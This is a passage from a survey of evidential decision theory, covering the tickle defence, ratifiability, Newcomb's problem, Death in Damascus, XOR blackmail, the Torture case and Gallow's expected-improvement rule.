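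Huttegger replies that one should compare the best versions of the two theories, and that any theory is hard to follow without access to its inputs. This reply is reasonable for ideal agents, but ordinary people can often tell which of two things they prefer without knowing how strongly they prefer it. Because a difference of 0.1 percentage points is enough to reverse EDT's advice, even slight uncertainty about the strength of their preferences could make them abstain.

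Neal defines Newcomb's problem so that nothing the player knows changes the probability that the prediction is correct, given her choice. This covers private knowledge, including how her deliberations are going. No metatickle can then screen off the prediction from her choice, so EDT recommends taking one box. The tickle defence is therefore best read as a claim that a player who knows her own mind could not be in Neal's situation. Whether she could depends on how the predictor works. If it detected a preference she already had when she arrived, she may be able to detect that preference too. If it worked out how her deliberation would end, she can't know as much as it does until she has finished deliberating.

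### Jeffrey's ratifiability test

According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990), examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey, who developed EDT, that the act with the highest evidential expected utility is not always the one to choose. Jeffrey kept EDT's formula for expected utility and added the idea of a *ratifiable* act, one that is optimal if chosen.

To test an option A, the agent supposes that she has made a final decision in favour of A but has not yet acted. She works out what this decision tells her about K. Using those probabilities, she compares going through with A against doing something else at the last moment. In symbols, the value of doing B after deciding on A is:

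V_A(B) = Σ_K P(K | she decides on A) × u(K, B)

An act A is ratifiable if V_A(A) is at least as high as V_A(B) for every alternative B. This test assumes that the decision already provides all the evidence about K that the act would provide.

| Decision | Value of going through with it | Value of switching | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 794,000 | 795,000 | No |
| Smoke | 207,000 | 206,000 | Yes |
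| Take one box | 990,000 | 991,000 | No |
| Take both boxes | 11,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Stay in Damascus | 0.1 | 8.9 | No |
| Flee to Aleppo | −0.9 | 9.9 | No |

Both values in each row use the same probabilities, as they would under CDT, so an act that does worse than another in every state can never pass.

The last two rows come from Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus problem. Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He reliably predicts where she will be and has already decided where to look. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo lowers her payoff by 1. The table assumes that Death is right 99% of the time. On its own, EDT recommends staying, since she will probably die either way and staying avoids the loss from the journey. But whichever city she decides on, she then has good reason to prefer the other. Neither option is therefore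 ratifiable, and a rule that permits only ratifiable options would exclude both.

Some causal theorists would have her use a random device, fleeing with the probability that makes the two cities equally attractive. Khan gives this probability as 0.474, but the payoffs above yield about 0.449. Randomizing helps only if she has such a device and Death cannot predict its result.

Both repairs make EDT recommend smoking, but they can also make it recommend taking two boxes, which is a drawback for anyone who favoured EDT because it recommended taking one. An evidentialist who wants to smoke and take one box must explain why the repair applies only to smoking. The tickle defence allows such an explanation, because a person can notice a craving before she decides but may have no way to find out what a good predictor foresaw. The ratifiability test does not, because it treats the decision itself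 as the evidence, and both cases involve a decision.

### Holding the correlated feature fixed

Dohrn proposes another way to find out when EDT is misleading, which is to look for a feature F that the agent's act does not influence, but that is correlated with the act and matters to the agent. In Coco's case, F is the premigraine state. If Coco is in that state, he overrates abstaining, because EDT has him treat the state as unlikely when he evaluates abstaining. If he is not in it, he underrates eating chocolate, because EDT has him treat the state as likely when he evaluates eating. Coco doesn't know whether he is in the state, but he knows that either way he would be valuing the acts as if the state differed between them, when it is the same whichever act he chooses.

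When EDT fails this test, Dohrn would have the agent replace her conditional probabilities for F with "fictive" ones, which are used only for this decision and are the same for every option. By default, they are the average of the original probabilities. If a migraine is worth −100, chocolate is worth 1, and the premigraine state has a probability of 90% given eating and 20% given abstaining, EDT gives −89 for eating and −20 for abstaining. With 55% for both options, the values are −54 and −55, so Coco eats the chocolate.

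Dohrn's method differs from CDT in a case due to the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he very much wants to live. In Dohrn's example, Paul's death is worth −100, the death of all psychopaths is worth 20 if Paul survives, and being a psychopath is worth −10 in itself. Pressing causes Paul's death if he is a psychopath, so the act makes a difference even when F is held fixed. With the averaged figure of 55% for both acts, pressing is worth −51.5 and not pressing −5.5. CDT uses his present probability of being a psychopath instead, and recommends pressing if this is below one in six. (Dohrn sets it at 25%, at which CDT also advises against pressing.)

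A committed evidentialist can reject the test. It holds F fixed because the act does not influence F, and EDT and CDT disagree about whether that is a reason to hold something fixed. Dohrn admits borrowing an aspect of CDT but thinks an evidentialist can accept it on epistemic grounds, since nobody should knowingly use evidence in a misleading way. The choice of an average is harder to defend. In Coco's case any equal figures would favour chocolate, but in Paul's the figure can determine which option the test favours, and Dohrn leaves the agent free to adjust it for caution.

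### What deliberation teaches the agent

Eells and Jeffrey both appeal to what the agent believes at the end of deliberation, and Huttegger complains that they say too little about how she arrives at those beliefs. Skyrms had modelled the process for Newcomb's problem. As the agent deliberates, her probability b of taking both boxes rises if taking both currently has the higher expected utility and falls if taking one does. She also learns about her own attitudes, which can change how much evidence her choice gives about whether the box is full. Let the gap be P(full | one box) − P(full | both boxes). By EDT's formula, taking one box is better whenever 1,000,000 × gap is more than 1,000, that is, when the gap is above 0.001.

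Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. For illustration, let the gap be 0.98 × 4b(1 − b), where b is her probability of taking both boxes. It is then 0.98 when b is one half and zero when b is 0 or 1. An undecided agent starts to favour one box, so b falls and the gap narrows. When b reaches about 0.00026, the gap is 0.001, the options tie, and she stops, almost but not quite certain of taking one box. She becomes certain of taking both only if b starts above about 0.99974. On this model, the metatickle does not reliably make EDT agree with CDT.

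Huttegger sees no reason for her to stop deliberating at a tie while her choice is still evidence about the box. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking as she deliberates, whatever the value of b. She may favour one box for a while, but once the gap falls below 0.001 she shifts towards taking both and becomes certain that she will. This happens from almost any starting point.

The model assumes that deliberation gradually removes the correlation, and Huttegger accepts that sometimes it does not. The agent may think the predictor knows things about how she decides that she can't discover by thinking. She then does not expect to choose purely from her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses, which Huttegger calls acting with *integrity*. Huttegger concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only for agents in this position.

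Neal's version of the problem remains a case of conflict because it stipulates that the predictor's accuracy, and so the gap, stays the same throughout. The twin prisoner's dilemma raises a different difficulty for Huttegger. Twins could match perfectly because each chooses purely from the same beliefs, desires and rule, so a correlation during deliberation need not be a sign that integrity has failed. An agent who knew those beliefs, desires and rule completely would know what her twin will do, but she would also know what she will do herself. She would then have no ordinary probabilities conditional on the option she was going to reject.

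Agreement is also harder to reach in Death in Damascus. Khan extended Huttegger's model to that problem and found that, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the result can depend on exactly how the gap closes.

### Acts the agent is certain not to perform

Because P(K | A) is undefined when P(A) is zero, EDT has trouble with acts that the agent is certain she will not perform. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, consider an agent who can take $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take $1. She cannot condition on taking $100, so they conclude that under EDT she takes $1. But the formula only leaves the value of taking $100 undefined, so she needs a further rule to ignore that option. With such a rule, she could choose any option just because she was already certain that she would.

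A natural reply is that nobody should be quite certain of her own acts, since a cosmic ray might strike her brain and change what she does. Yudkowsky and Soares base a problem on this possibility. An agent chooses between $1 and $100, but very occasionally a ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she is almost sure that she will choose $1. If she takes $100, a ray is the likely explanation, so she can expect to lose about $900 overall. Under EDT she therefore takes $1, as she believed she would. If she had been almost sure that she would choose $100, taking $1 would have been evidence of a ray, and she would have taken $100.

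This trap requires the agent to be almost certain that she would not choose $100 without interference. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, she takes $1 only if her probability of choosing $100 without interference is below about nine in a million. If that probability is one in ten thousand, taking $100 implies only about a 1% chance of a ray and is worth about $90. Experience will not correct such an extreme belief, because she keeps confirming it. Forcing her to try each option now and then at random would keep P(A) above zero, but a rare act might then be evidence mainly that the randomiser had chosen it.

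Treating an act as evidence about the past is different from reasoning "I will probably do A, so I should do A". *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell, 2019) calls that inference fallacious and notes that neither EDT nor CDT justifies it, because the probability of an act is not used to calculate its expected utility. In the cosmic ray case, the agent's low expectation of taking $100 matters indirectly, because it changes the most likely explanation for her taking it.

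### Whether a deliberating agent can predict her choice

Some philosophers deny that she should have these probabilities at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, holds that someone choosing among several options must regard each as a serious possibility, and argues that she should assign no probability to taking any particular one. Suppose she prefers $100 to $1, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she takes the $100. She can make sure of winning, so she should be willing to pay anything up to $10 for the bet. If the odds she accepts measure her beliefs, she is certain that she will take the $100. Taking $1 is then not a serious possibility, so it is not an option. The same reasoning removes every option she thinks inferior, which leaves a theory of rational choice with nothing to rule out.

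Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, examines this argument critically. One of his objections is that an agent's willingness to buy the bet and take the $100 does not show what she would pay for the bet on its own. Levi answers that the bet stands on its own only when she does not control the choice, and then she is not deliberating. Levi allows that she could have probabilities for her options without contradiction, provided that she doesn't use them to calculate expected values. Like Spohn, Levi thinks that such probabilities would have no use in deliberation.

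Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects Levi's thesis that a person cannot assign probabilities to her options while she deliberates. Liu and Price (2019) quote several of his reasons in *Heart of DARCness*. If Levi were right, a person's probabilities for her options would vanish when she began to deliberate and return when she finished, and neither change would be an ordinary response to evidence. She could also lack probabilities for other events. For example, a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, who knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, could not assign a probability to her worrying. Onlookers could assign probabilities to his choice while he could not, even though he has better evidence than they do.

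Liu and Price reply that gaps of this kind are ordinary. If Miss Marple was 75% sure that the butler did it, and is now thinking over new evidence, it would be misleading to say that she is 75% sure. She has suspended her opinion until she finishes, although a constable who knows nothing of the evidence may still have one. Liu and Price regard deliberation as the same kind of updating, applied to what one will do. In a companion paper, *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, they argue that much of the dispute is about words. If beliefs are defined as whatever betting behaviour reveals, a deliberating agent has none about her present choice, but under a slightly broader definition she has some.

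James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007) that an agent can have beliefs about what she is about to do, and that these beliefs are closely tied to the causes of her doing it. The agent is therefore free to believe what she likes about her own act, and doing so creates evidence that can outweigh any earlier correlation between acts and states. Joyce uses this argument against Jeffrey's later view that players in Newcomb's problem are not making free choices, and concludes that the problem is a genuine counterexample to evidential decision theory.

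For EDT, the important question is whether P(K | A) can make sense when P(A) does not. Hájek warns that gaps would threaten the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio. An evidentialist who agrees with Levi could instead treat conditional probability as basic, so that "the box is 99% likely to be full, given that I take one box" does not depend on any probability of taking one box. This option is not available in the models of Skyrms and Huttegger, because b is one of the quantities they track, and Huttegger assumes that agents have it. CDT also has a problem in Death in Damascus, where its advice depends on where the woman expects to go, but not in Newcomb's problem.

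## The objection that evidential reasoning is wishful thinking

EDT can advise an agent to give up a sure $1,000 because giving it up is a sign that the box in front of her is already full. Many causal decision theorists regard this as a kind of wishful thinking. Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that an act's utility should measure how far the agent expects it to bring about what she wants, not how welcome the news of it should be to her. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis accused EDT of an irrational policy of managing the news and of commending as rational the proverbial ostrich, which hides its head in the sand to avoid seeing a danger it still faces.

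The objection can be set out in three premises:

1. EDT gives an act credit for raising the probability of good facts that the act does not influence.
2. Choosing an act for that credit is acting for the sake of good news.
3. Acting for the sake of good news is irrational.

It follows that EDT's advice is irrational wherever it depends on that credit.

The first premise is true by EDT's own formula, and in Newcomb's problem nothing except this credit favours taking one box.

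The second premise is less secure. A one-boxer can answer that she wants a million dollars, not the pleasure of hearing that she has it, and that she uses the news only to learn which act goes with the money. Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT but concede that this reply has some force. Someone who wants to know how well off she would be after doing A need only consider the possibilities in which she does A, and P(K | A) is the probability of K among those.

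Evidentialists also deny the third premise. Jeffrey, whom Gallow quotes, saw no practical difference between preferring an act and preferring the news of it, "for you make the news". Ahmed (2021) argues in *Evidential Decision Theory* that people will decide better if they think about what their decisions reveal instead of what they cause. Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's earlier book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the dispute as being about whether rational choice aims at good effects or good news. If that is the dispute, the third premise simply denies EDT, and a critic needs an independent reason to believe the premise.

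### What the charge could mean

The phrase "wishful thinking" covers several failings, and EDT has only one of the habits it suggests.

Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed would reserve the word "ostrich-like" for theories that recommend changing one's own beliefs for comfort, for example by taking a pill that convinces one that everything is fine. EDT does not recommend this. Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem could take a pill that made her certain the opaque box was full. EDT evaluates the pill using her current probabilities. If people who take it find full boxes no more often than people who don't, it has no value to her beyond any value she places on feeling falsely confident. Ahmed also points out that, in looser senses of the word, every standard decision theory is ostrich-like.

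Wishful thinking usually means believing something because one wants it to be true, and EDT does not involve this either. The agent settles her conditional probabilities before she brings in her utilities. If the prize in the opaque box rose from one million dollars to ten million, she would have more reason to take one box, but she would not think the box any more likely to be full. An agent's desires can be evidence, but sometimes they are evidence of something she does not want. In the smoking lesion problem, a strong wish to smoke is evidence that she has the lesion, which causes cancer.

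EDT involves valuing an act as evidence of facts that the act does not change. The critic has to show that this is a mistake and that comparing it with self-deception is justified.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidentialists have usually defended the practice by pointing out that it makes more money. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis describes one-boxers taunting two-boxers with the title's question. One-boxers have millions while two-boxers have only thousands, which seems to show that two-boxers are choosing badly.

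Lewis replies that two-boxers never had any choice about whether to have a million, because no million was available by the time they chose. Gibbard and Harper conclude that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will do well. Lewis prefers to call them "pre-rewarded", so that nobody thinks the irrational choice causes the reward.

He then considers whether a one-boxer must accept that moral, and decides, with regret, that she need not. Imagine that the predictor changes sides. From now on he fills the opaque box only if he predicts that the player will make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational, and if EDT counts neither as irrational he leaves it empty. The player knows this and trusts his predictions. There are then three possibilities:

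- EDT counts one-boxing as irrational. Then one-boxers almost always find a million and two-boxers almost never do, so one-boxing is what EDT recommends.
- EDT counts two-boxing as irrational. Then two-boxers almost always find a million, so two-boxing is what EDT recommends.
- The two choices tie. Then the box is almost certainly empty whatever she does, and EDT recommends taking both for the extra $1,000.

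Each possibility contradicts itself, so nobody could set up this game. Some people suggested to Lewis that the player could be certain from the start that she would act rationally, and so infer that there was no million for her and take both boxes. He answered that a player who is already certain what she will do is no longer deliberating, and the value of the other choice is then undefined.

By CDT's standard, irrational people get rich in every round of Newcomb's problem, but someone who judges by EDT can never expect to see irrationality rewarded, because a reward she can foresee for a choice makes that choice rational by her standard. Lewis calls this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality*, a later paper, also defends the view that the argument leaves the dispute over CDT unresolved.

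Yudkowsky and Soares think more can be said for the argument that one-boxers end up richer. They agree that some problems are unfair. A predictor could reward only people who follow "alphabetical decision theory", which selects whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and their success would not be a reason to adopt their theory. But that predictor rewards people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason. Yudkowsky and Soares propose to compare theories only on problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They admit that this is hard to make precise. For example, if someone punishes everyone who acts the way a copy of a certain FDT agent acts, the payoffs depend only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses.

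### Who faces the same choice

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a discussion of Ahmed's earlier book, Schwarz compares the argument with the bad advice that one should fly first class because everyone who does is rich, while most people in economy are comparatively poor. No existing decision theory endorses this advice. The analogy works well against anyone who thinks that one-boxers' winnings alone show that one-boxing is rational. It works less well against EDT, because a traveller generally knows her bank balance before she buys a ticket, and once she knows it, buying the ticket gives her no further evidence about her wealth.

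A second example, which Schwarz takes from Frank Arntzenius, is more damaging because in it EDT gives the losing advice. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A gambler must bet on one of the teams:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If she hears that it will win, a bet on the Yankees is worth $1 under EDT and a bet on the Red Sox is worth $2. If she hears that it will lose, the Yankees bet is worth −$2 and the Red Sox bet is worth −$1. Under EDT she should therefore bet on the Red Sox either way, and she loses an average of 70 cents a game by doing so. Under CDT she should bet on the Yankees as long as she thinks they are more than two-thirds likely to win, and a gambler who always bets on them gains an average of 70 cents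 a game.

Schwarz reports Ahmed's reply that a foreseeable return is one the gambler can foresee from the evidence she has when she bets. Since she has heard that she will win, she can foresee $2 from the Red Sox and only $1 from the Yankees. Schwarz thinks this reply makes the argument depend on EDT. The fact that one-boxers end up rich was supposed to be a plain statistic that anyone could read. If the only returns that count are expected returns conditional on the act and the agent's present evidence, the argument for EDT assumes EDT.

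He traces the trouble to disagreement over who faces the same choice. Suppose a host offers a fine menu to guests who have defended CDT, and a choice between rotten meat and stale bread to guests who have defended EDT. The causal theorists eat better, but nobody would call that evidence for CDT, because the two groups had different options. Ahmed groups people by what they know when they choose, and then one-boxers do better. Schwarz groups them by all the relevant facts outside their control, including the contents of the box, and then two-boxers do better by $1,000 in every group. Supporters of FDT group people together even if they see different things in the boxes. Schwarz admits that he has no justification for his grouping that an opponent would have to accept, and he thinks nobody else has one for theirs.

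### Why Newcomb's problem is a poor test

Isaacs and Levinstein argue that even if one-boxing were a mistake, the mistake need not be managing the news. Other theories recommend one-boxing for reasons unrelated to news. One is FDT, which ignores mere correlations like the one in the smoking lesion problem. Under cohesive decision theory, which Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010, an agent should do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the start of her life, before anybody made predictions about her, and she would have wanted to bind herself to one-boxing.

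One may reject both theories, but neither has the flaw Lewis described, so the recommendation to take one box is not ostrich-like in itself. EDT could still give respectable advice for a bad reason. To show that it does, a critic needs a case in which the only thing to gain is news, and in which every theory that ignores news recommends against giving anything up for it. Isaacs and Levinstein think they have found one.

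### John and the red light

In the case called Torture, captors toss a fair coin without showing it to their prisoner, John. If it lands heads, they will free him unharmed, and if tails, they will torture him. First they put him through two rounds in which a device flashes red or green. The light is green with 90% probability after heads and red with 90% probability after tails. John has a decision to make only if he sees red, when he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it will certainly flash red in any later round. After each round, the captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same decision whenever he sees red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

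Paying cannot change how the coin landed, but John's credence that he faces torture is 0.9 if he does not pay and lower if he does. If he pays, he is someone who pays on red, so the two lights are either both red, or green then red. If both are red, the second light was rigged and carries no information, so the chance of torture is 90%. If the first was green, the two lights are equally strong evidence for opposite outcomes, so the chance is 50%. As long as John is not sure that this is the first round, his credence in torture given that he pays is strictly between 0.5 and 0.9.

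Suppose 200 men go through this, and the coin lands heads for 100 of them and tails for the other 100. If none of them pays, each man sees two independent lights. If all of them pay on red, then of the 100 men with tails, 90 see red in both rounds and 9 of the other 10 see it only in the second. Of the 100 men with heads, 10 see red in both rounds and 9 see it only in the second.

| | Red lights seen by men who face torture | Red lights seen by men who will go free | Share of red lights that precede torture |
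|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Everybody pays on red | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

If John gives equal weight to every red light he might be seeing, paying lowers his credence by 3.3 percentage points. If he pays, he expects to spend about $1.92, since he probably also pays in the other round. Under EDT, he should therefore pay if avoiding torture is worth more to him than about $58.

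The captors torture 100 men in both rows. The payers get 18 extra red lights for their money, which makes each red light slightly less alarming. John should keep his money under both CDT and FDT. The reason under CDT is that paying does not affect the coin, and the reason under FDT is that the output of his decision procedure has no bearing on it either.

The details make the advice look worse. A red light in the first round precedes torture 90% of the time whether or not the men pay, so the whole reduction comes from the second round, where 99 of the payers' 118 red lights go to men who face torture. But a man who pays in the second round has no later light to rig. His dollar gets him only evidence that he would have paid earlier, and that the current light may therefore mean little. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to a migraine sufferer whose biotech company warns her of each attack a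 day ahead and offers, for a fee, to mix in false alarms. EDT does not recommend buying the false alarms, since her risk of a migraine is the same either way. But when a warning comes, she would be glad to learn that she had bought them.

The taunt about riches now counts against EDT. Payers are tortured as often as the others, and the 200 of them hand over $218. An evidentialist could object, in the spirit of Ahmed's reply about the gambler, that we should compare people at moments when they have the same evidence, and that among men looking at a red light, the payers do have better prospects, as the table shows. But the captors torture a man only once, however many red lights he has seen, so it is hard to see why anyone choosing on his behalf would count lights instead of men.

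Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the tickle defence of EDT fails here because John's choice itself matters, not some prior inclination. They concede that a ratifiability requirement would probably change the verdict, but they doubt such requirements, which sometimes forbid every option. For readers who think that losing one's memory is already a failure of rationality, they offer a version in which John has a twin and both are sure they will make the same choice.

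### How the case depends on self-locating belief

John is uncertain about both the coin and which round he is in. His beliefs about the round are *self-locating beliefs*, which are about where or when one is rather than what the world is like. Philosophers disagree about how self-locating beliefs should affect beliefs about the world, and on one view the argument against EDT fails.

The view is the *Relevance Limiting Thesis*, which holds that only evidence about what the world is like should change an agent's opinion of what the world is like. If so, when John sees red *now*, he learns only that he sees red at least once, so he should count men rather than lights. Whether or not the men pay, 118 of the 200 see red at least once, and 99 of those face torture. John's credence that he faces torture is therefore about 84% either way. Paying gives him no evidence that he will avoid it, so under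 EDT he should keep his dollar.

Isaacs and Levinstein accept this calculation but note that most philosophers reject the thesis, partly because of cases like this one. Suppose the device flashed green, green and red instead of a single green, and green, red and red instead of a single red. John would be sure in advance of seeing both colours, so according to the thesis he could learn nothing about the coin from them, even though red flashes are more common after tails.

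Isaacs and Levinstein also use a device of Michael Titelbaum's to change Torture so that the thesis no longer matters. One light is now bright and the other dim, and a second fair coin decides which comes first. No man now has the same experience twice. If John sees a dim red light, he can rule out every possibility in which no dim red light occurs, which is ordinary evidence about the world. His credence in torture is again 0.9 if he does not pay and about 0.867 if he does. They say that all the major views about self-locating belief give these figures, because John has the same number of experiences however the coins land.

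Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) raises a different complaint against EDT, based on self-locating belief. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman once or twice depending on a coin toss, and she cannot remember one waking at the next. Under EDT, she reasons that if she accepts a bet now, she accepts it on every waking. Rachael Briggs had offered a proof that an evidential agent is safe from Dutch books if she is a halfer, meaning that on waking she still gives heads a probability of one half. Conitzer constructs a Dutch book against such an agent, and blames EDT more than her answer to the puzzle. One reply is to deny that her beliefs can be affected in the way the construction requires.

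### Paying not to know

An agent who follows EDT will also pay to avoid information in a case that Isaacs and Levinstein call Optional Newcomb, but there the payment has a purpose. The boxes are the same as in the standard Newcomb problem. Before the agent chooses, the experimenters will tell her what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1 not to. The predictor is good at foreseeing both whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take.

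Suppose she knows that she will follow EDT throughout. Once she knows the contents, she will take both boxes, because that gets her $1,000 more whatever the contents are. The predictor will have foreseen this and probably left the opaque box empty. If the predictor is 99% reliable, letting the experimenters speak is worth about $11,000 to her. If she pays for their silence, she will take one box, which is worth $990,000 minus the dollar she paid.

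She would rather commit herself, without paying, to taking one box whatever she hears. Since she cannot do that, paying the dollar stops her later self from making a choice that she now regards as a mistake. A causal theorist will find this strange, but for the same reason that they find one-boxing strange. John has no later decision that paying could affect. Whether or not he pays, he will eventually learn his fate and can do nothing about it.

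### The letter about termites

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a simpler case, which Yudkowsky and Soares retell under the name XOR blackmail. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, known for honesty, finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

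Given that the letter came, the house has no termites if she pays and has termites if she refuses. Under EDT, paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing is worth −$1,000,000, so she pays. CDT recommends refusing, because her choice now can't affect whether the house has termites. FDT also recommends refusing, because a different output from her decision procedure would have changed whether the letter came, but not whether the house had termites.

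To see what paying achieves, suppose that 1,000 owners hear such a rumour and that it is true of 10 of them:

| | Who receives the letter | Loss to each recipient | Average loss to all 1,000 owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All would pay | The 990 without termites | $1,000 | $10,990 |
| All would refuse | The 10 with termites | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Ten houses have termites in both rows. Among people who have received the letter, payers are far better off than refusers, and an evidentialist can cite this in her defence. But people with sound houses receive the letter only because they would pay. The original version involves larger sums. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer asks for $100 million. An agent that would pay has an expected loss of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one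 that would refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that neither self-knowledge nor ratification can rescue EDT here, because the homeowner pays even if she is sure she will pay. They seem right about self-knowledge, since she needs to know whether the house has termites, and the letter ties that to what she does. Whether they are right about ratification depends on how one applies the test. On Jeffrey's version, once she has decided to pay, she should think the house is sound and that she would save $1,000 by changing her mind. Paying is therefore not ratifiable, but refusing is. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a perfect predictor also foresees last-minute changes of mind, so even after deciding to pay, she should take an actual refusal to mean termites. In that case, her decision doesn't give her all the evidence that her act would, and Jeffrey's test does not apply.

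Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the letter counts against EDT, but consider Torture the stronger case. Torture requires only a man who knows he would do the same thing again in the same situation, not an uncanny predictor. John also interferes with the signal himself, whereas the homeowner responds to a signal that somebody else designed. The letter's advantage is that it involves no memory loss or doubt about what time it is.

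### News about what an act improves

Gallow accepts the objection to EDT but thinks causal theorists drew the wrong lesson from it when they decided to ignore everything an act reveals about the background. Gallow thinks the agent should ignore what her act reveals about how much good the world has already provided, but should consider what it reveals about how much better or worse it makes things than the alternative would.

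For a choice between A and B, the improvement that she expects from A, given that she does A, is

I(A over B) = Σ_K P(K | A) × [u(K, A) − u(K, B)]

She calculates the same quantity for B over A, using P(K | B), and picks the act with the higher value. The probabilities are conditional, as in EDT. But because the formula subtracts what the other act would yield in the same state, any good she would have had either way cancels out.

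Gallow applies this to a version of Death in Damascus where travel doesn't reduce the payoff. Survival is worth 10 and death 0. Death tends to predict Damascus, so he is there 90% of the time if the agent goes there, but he is in Aleppo only 60% of the time if she goes to Aleppo. In a companion case, a fairy godmother who predicts each choice with the same accuracy as Death leaves a cake worth 10 in the city where she expects the agent to go.

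| | EDT's value | Expected improvement over the other act |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: one box | $990,000 | −$1,000 |
| Newcomb: both boxes | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| Death: Aleppo | 4 | −2 |
| Death: Damascus | 1 | −8 |
| Cake: Aleppo | 6 | 2 |
| Cake: Damascus | 9 | 8 |

Gallow's rule agrees with CDT in Newcomb's problem and with EDT in the other two cases. In the Death case, ordinary CDT favours Aleppo until the agent is more than 80% confident that she will go there, and then it favours Damascus. In the cake case, it recommends Aleppo if she starts out more than 80% confident that she will go there, even though the cake is more reliably waiting for people who go to Damascus. Gallow finds the Death result especially troubling because the change of advice is predictable. The agent could have worked out beforehand that deciding on Aleppo would be evidence that Death was there, so she should have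 taken that into account before deciding.

Under the same rule, John and the homeowner should keep their money. Paying leaves John a dollar worse off and the homeowner $1,000 worse off in every background state, so neither can expect an improvement from it. The rule also suggests an answer to the taunt about riches. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, Chloe comes to hold that the symptom of rationality is the wealth people create over the long run, not the wealth they have. In Newcomb's problem, a fortune is usually already in the room when one-boxers choose, and they leave $1,000 of it behind.

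With three or more options, pairwise preferences can form a cycle. Gallow describes three boxes, P, Q and R, for which a predictor's habits give the agent a reason of strength 115 to prefer P to Q, one of strength 80 to prefer Q to R, and one of strength 15 to prefer R to P. David James Barnett, who agrees with Gallow about choices between two acts, would allow the agent all three preferences. Gallow considers that irrational and thinks the agent should act on the strongest reasons first and drop any that would complete a cycle. The agent then ranks P above Q and Q above R.

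However, Gallow's rule can recommend an act that does worse than an alternative in every state. In an example from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, the agent points at a white box or a black box and gets what is inside. A predictor has put $100 in whichever box it did not expect her to point at. The predictor is always right about people who point with the left hand, but only half the time about people who point with the right, and using the right hand costs $1. The rule recommends using the right hand, even though pointing at the same box with the left would pay $1 more wherever the money is.

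That seems sensible, since left-handed pointers always get nothing and right-handed pointers average $49. Gallow defends the verdict by noting that anyone who points with the left hand can be sure the other box would have been better. But the usual argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes is that doing so is better whatever the opaque box contains, and Gallow can no longer treat that argument as decisive in every case. A causal theorist who adopts the rule has to explain why the argument holds for Newcomb's boxes but fails in this case.

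## Whether the past would have been different had one acted differently

When causal decision theorists recommend taking both of Newcomb's boxes, they hold the contents of the opaque box fixed and vary only the agent's act. The charge that EDT is wishful thinking depends on a similar assumption, that the good facts EDT counts in an act's favor would have held anyway. Holding the past fixed in this way is harder to justify than it seems if the laws of nature are deterministic.

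Laws are deterministic if any two possible worlds that obey them and are exactly alike at one time are exactly alike at all times. Suppose our laws are deterministic and the agent takes one box. Then she takes one box in every possible world that obeys our laws and was in the same state as ours yesterday. If she had taken both boxes, either the world would have been in a different state yesterday or something would have happened that our laws forbid.

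An agent seems to have no control over the distant past or the laws of nature, but under determinism the two together entail what she will do. So when she imagines acting otherwise, she can hold the past fixed or the laws fixed, but not both. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz (2014) explains that this happens because facts outside an agent's causal control can together entail a fact that is within it.

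### Backtracking counterfactuals

McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* borrows an example from Frank Jackson. Fred stands on the edge of a tall roof with no net below, then steps back without jumping. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived. Both seem right, because the first assumes there is still no net, while the second assumes Fred still wants to live. The second remark is a *backtracking counterfactual*, which implies that an earlier fact would have been different if a later one had been.

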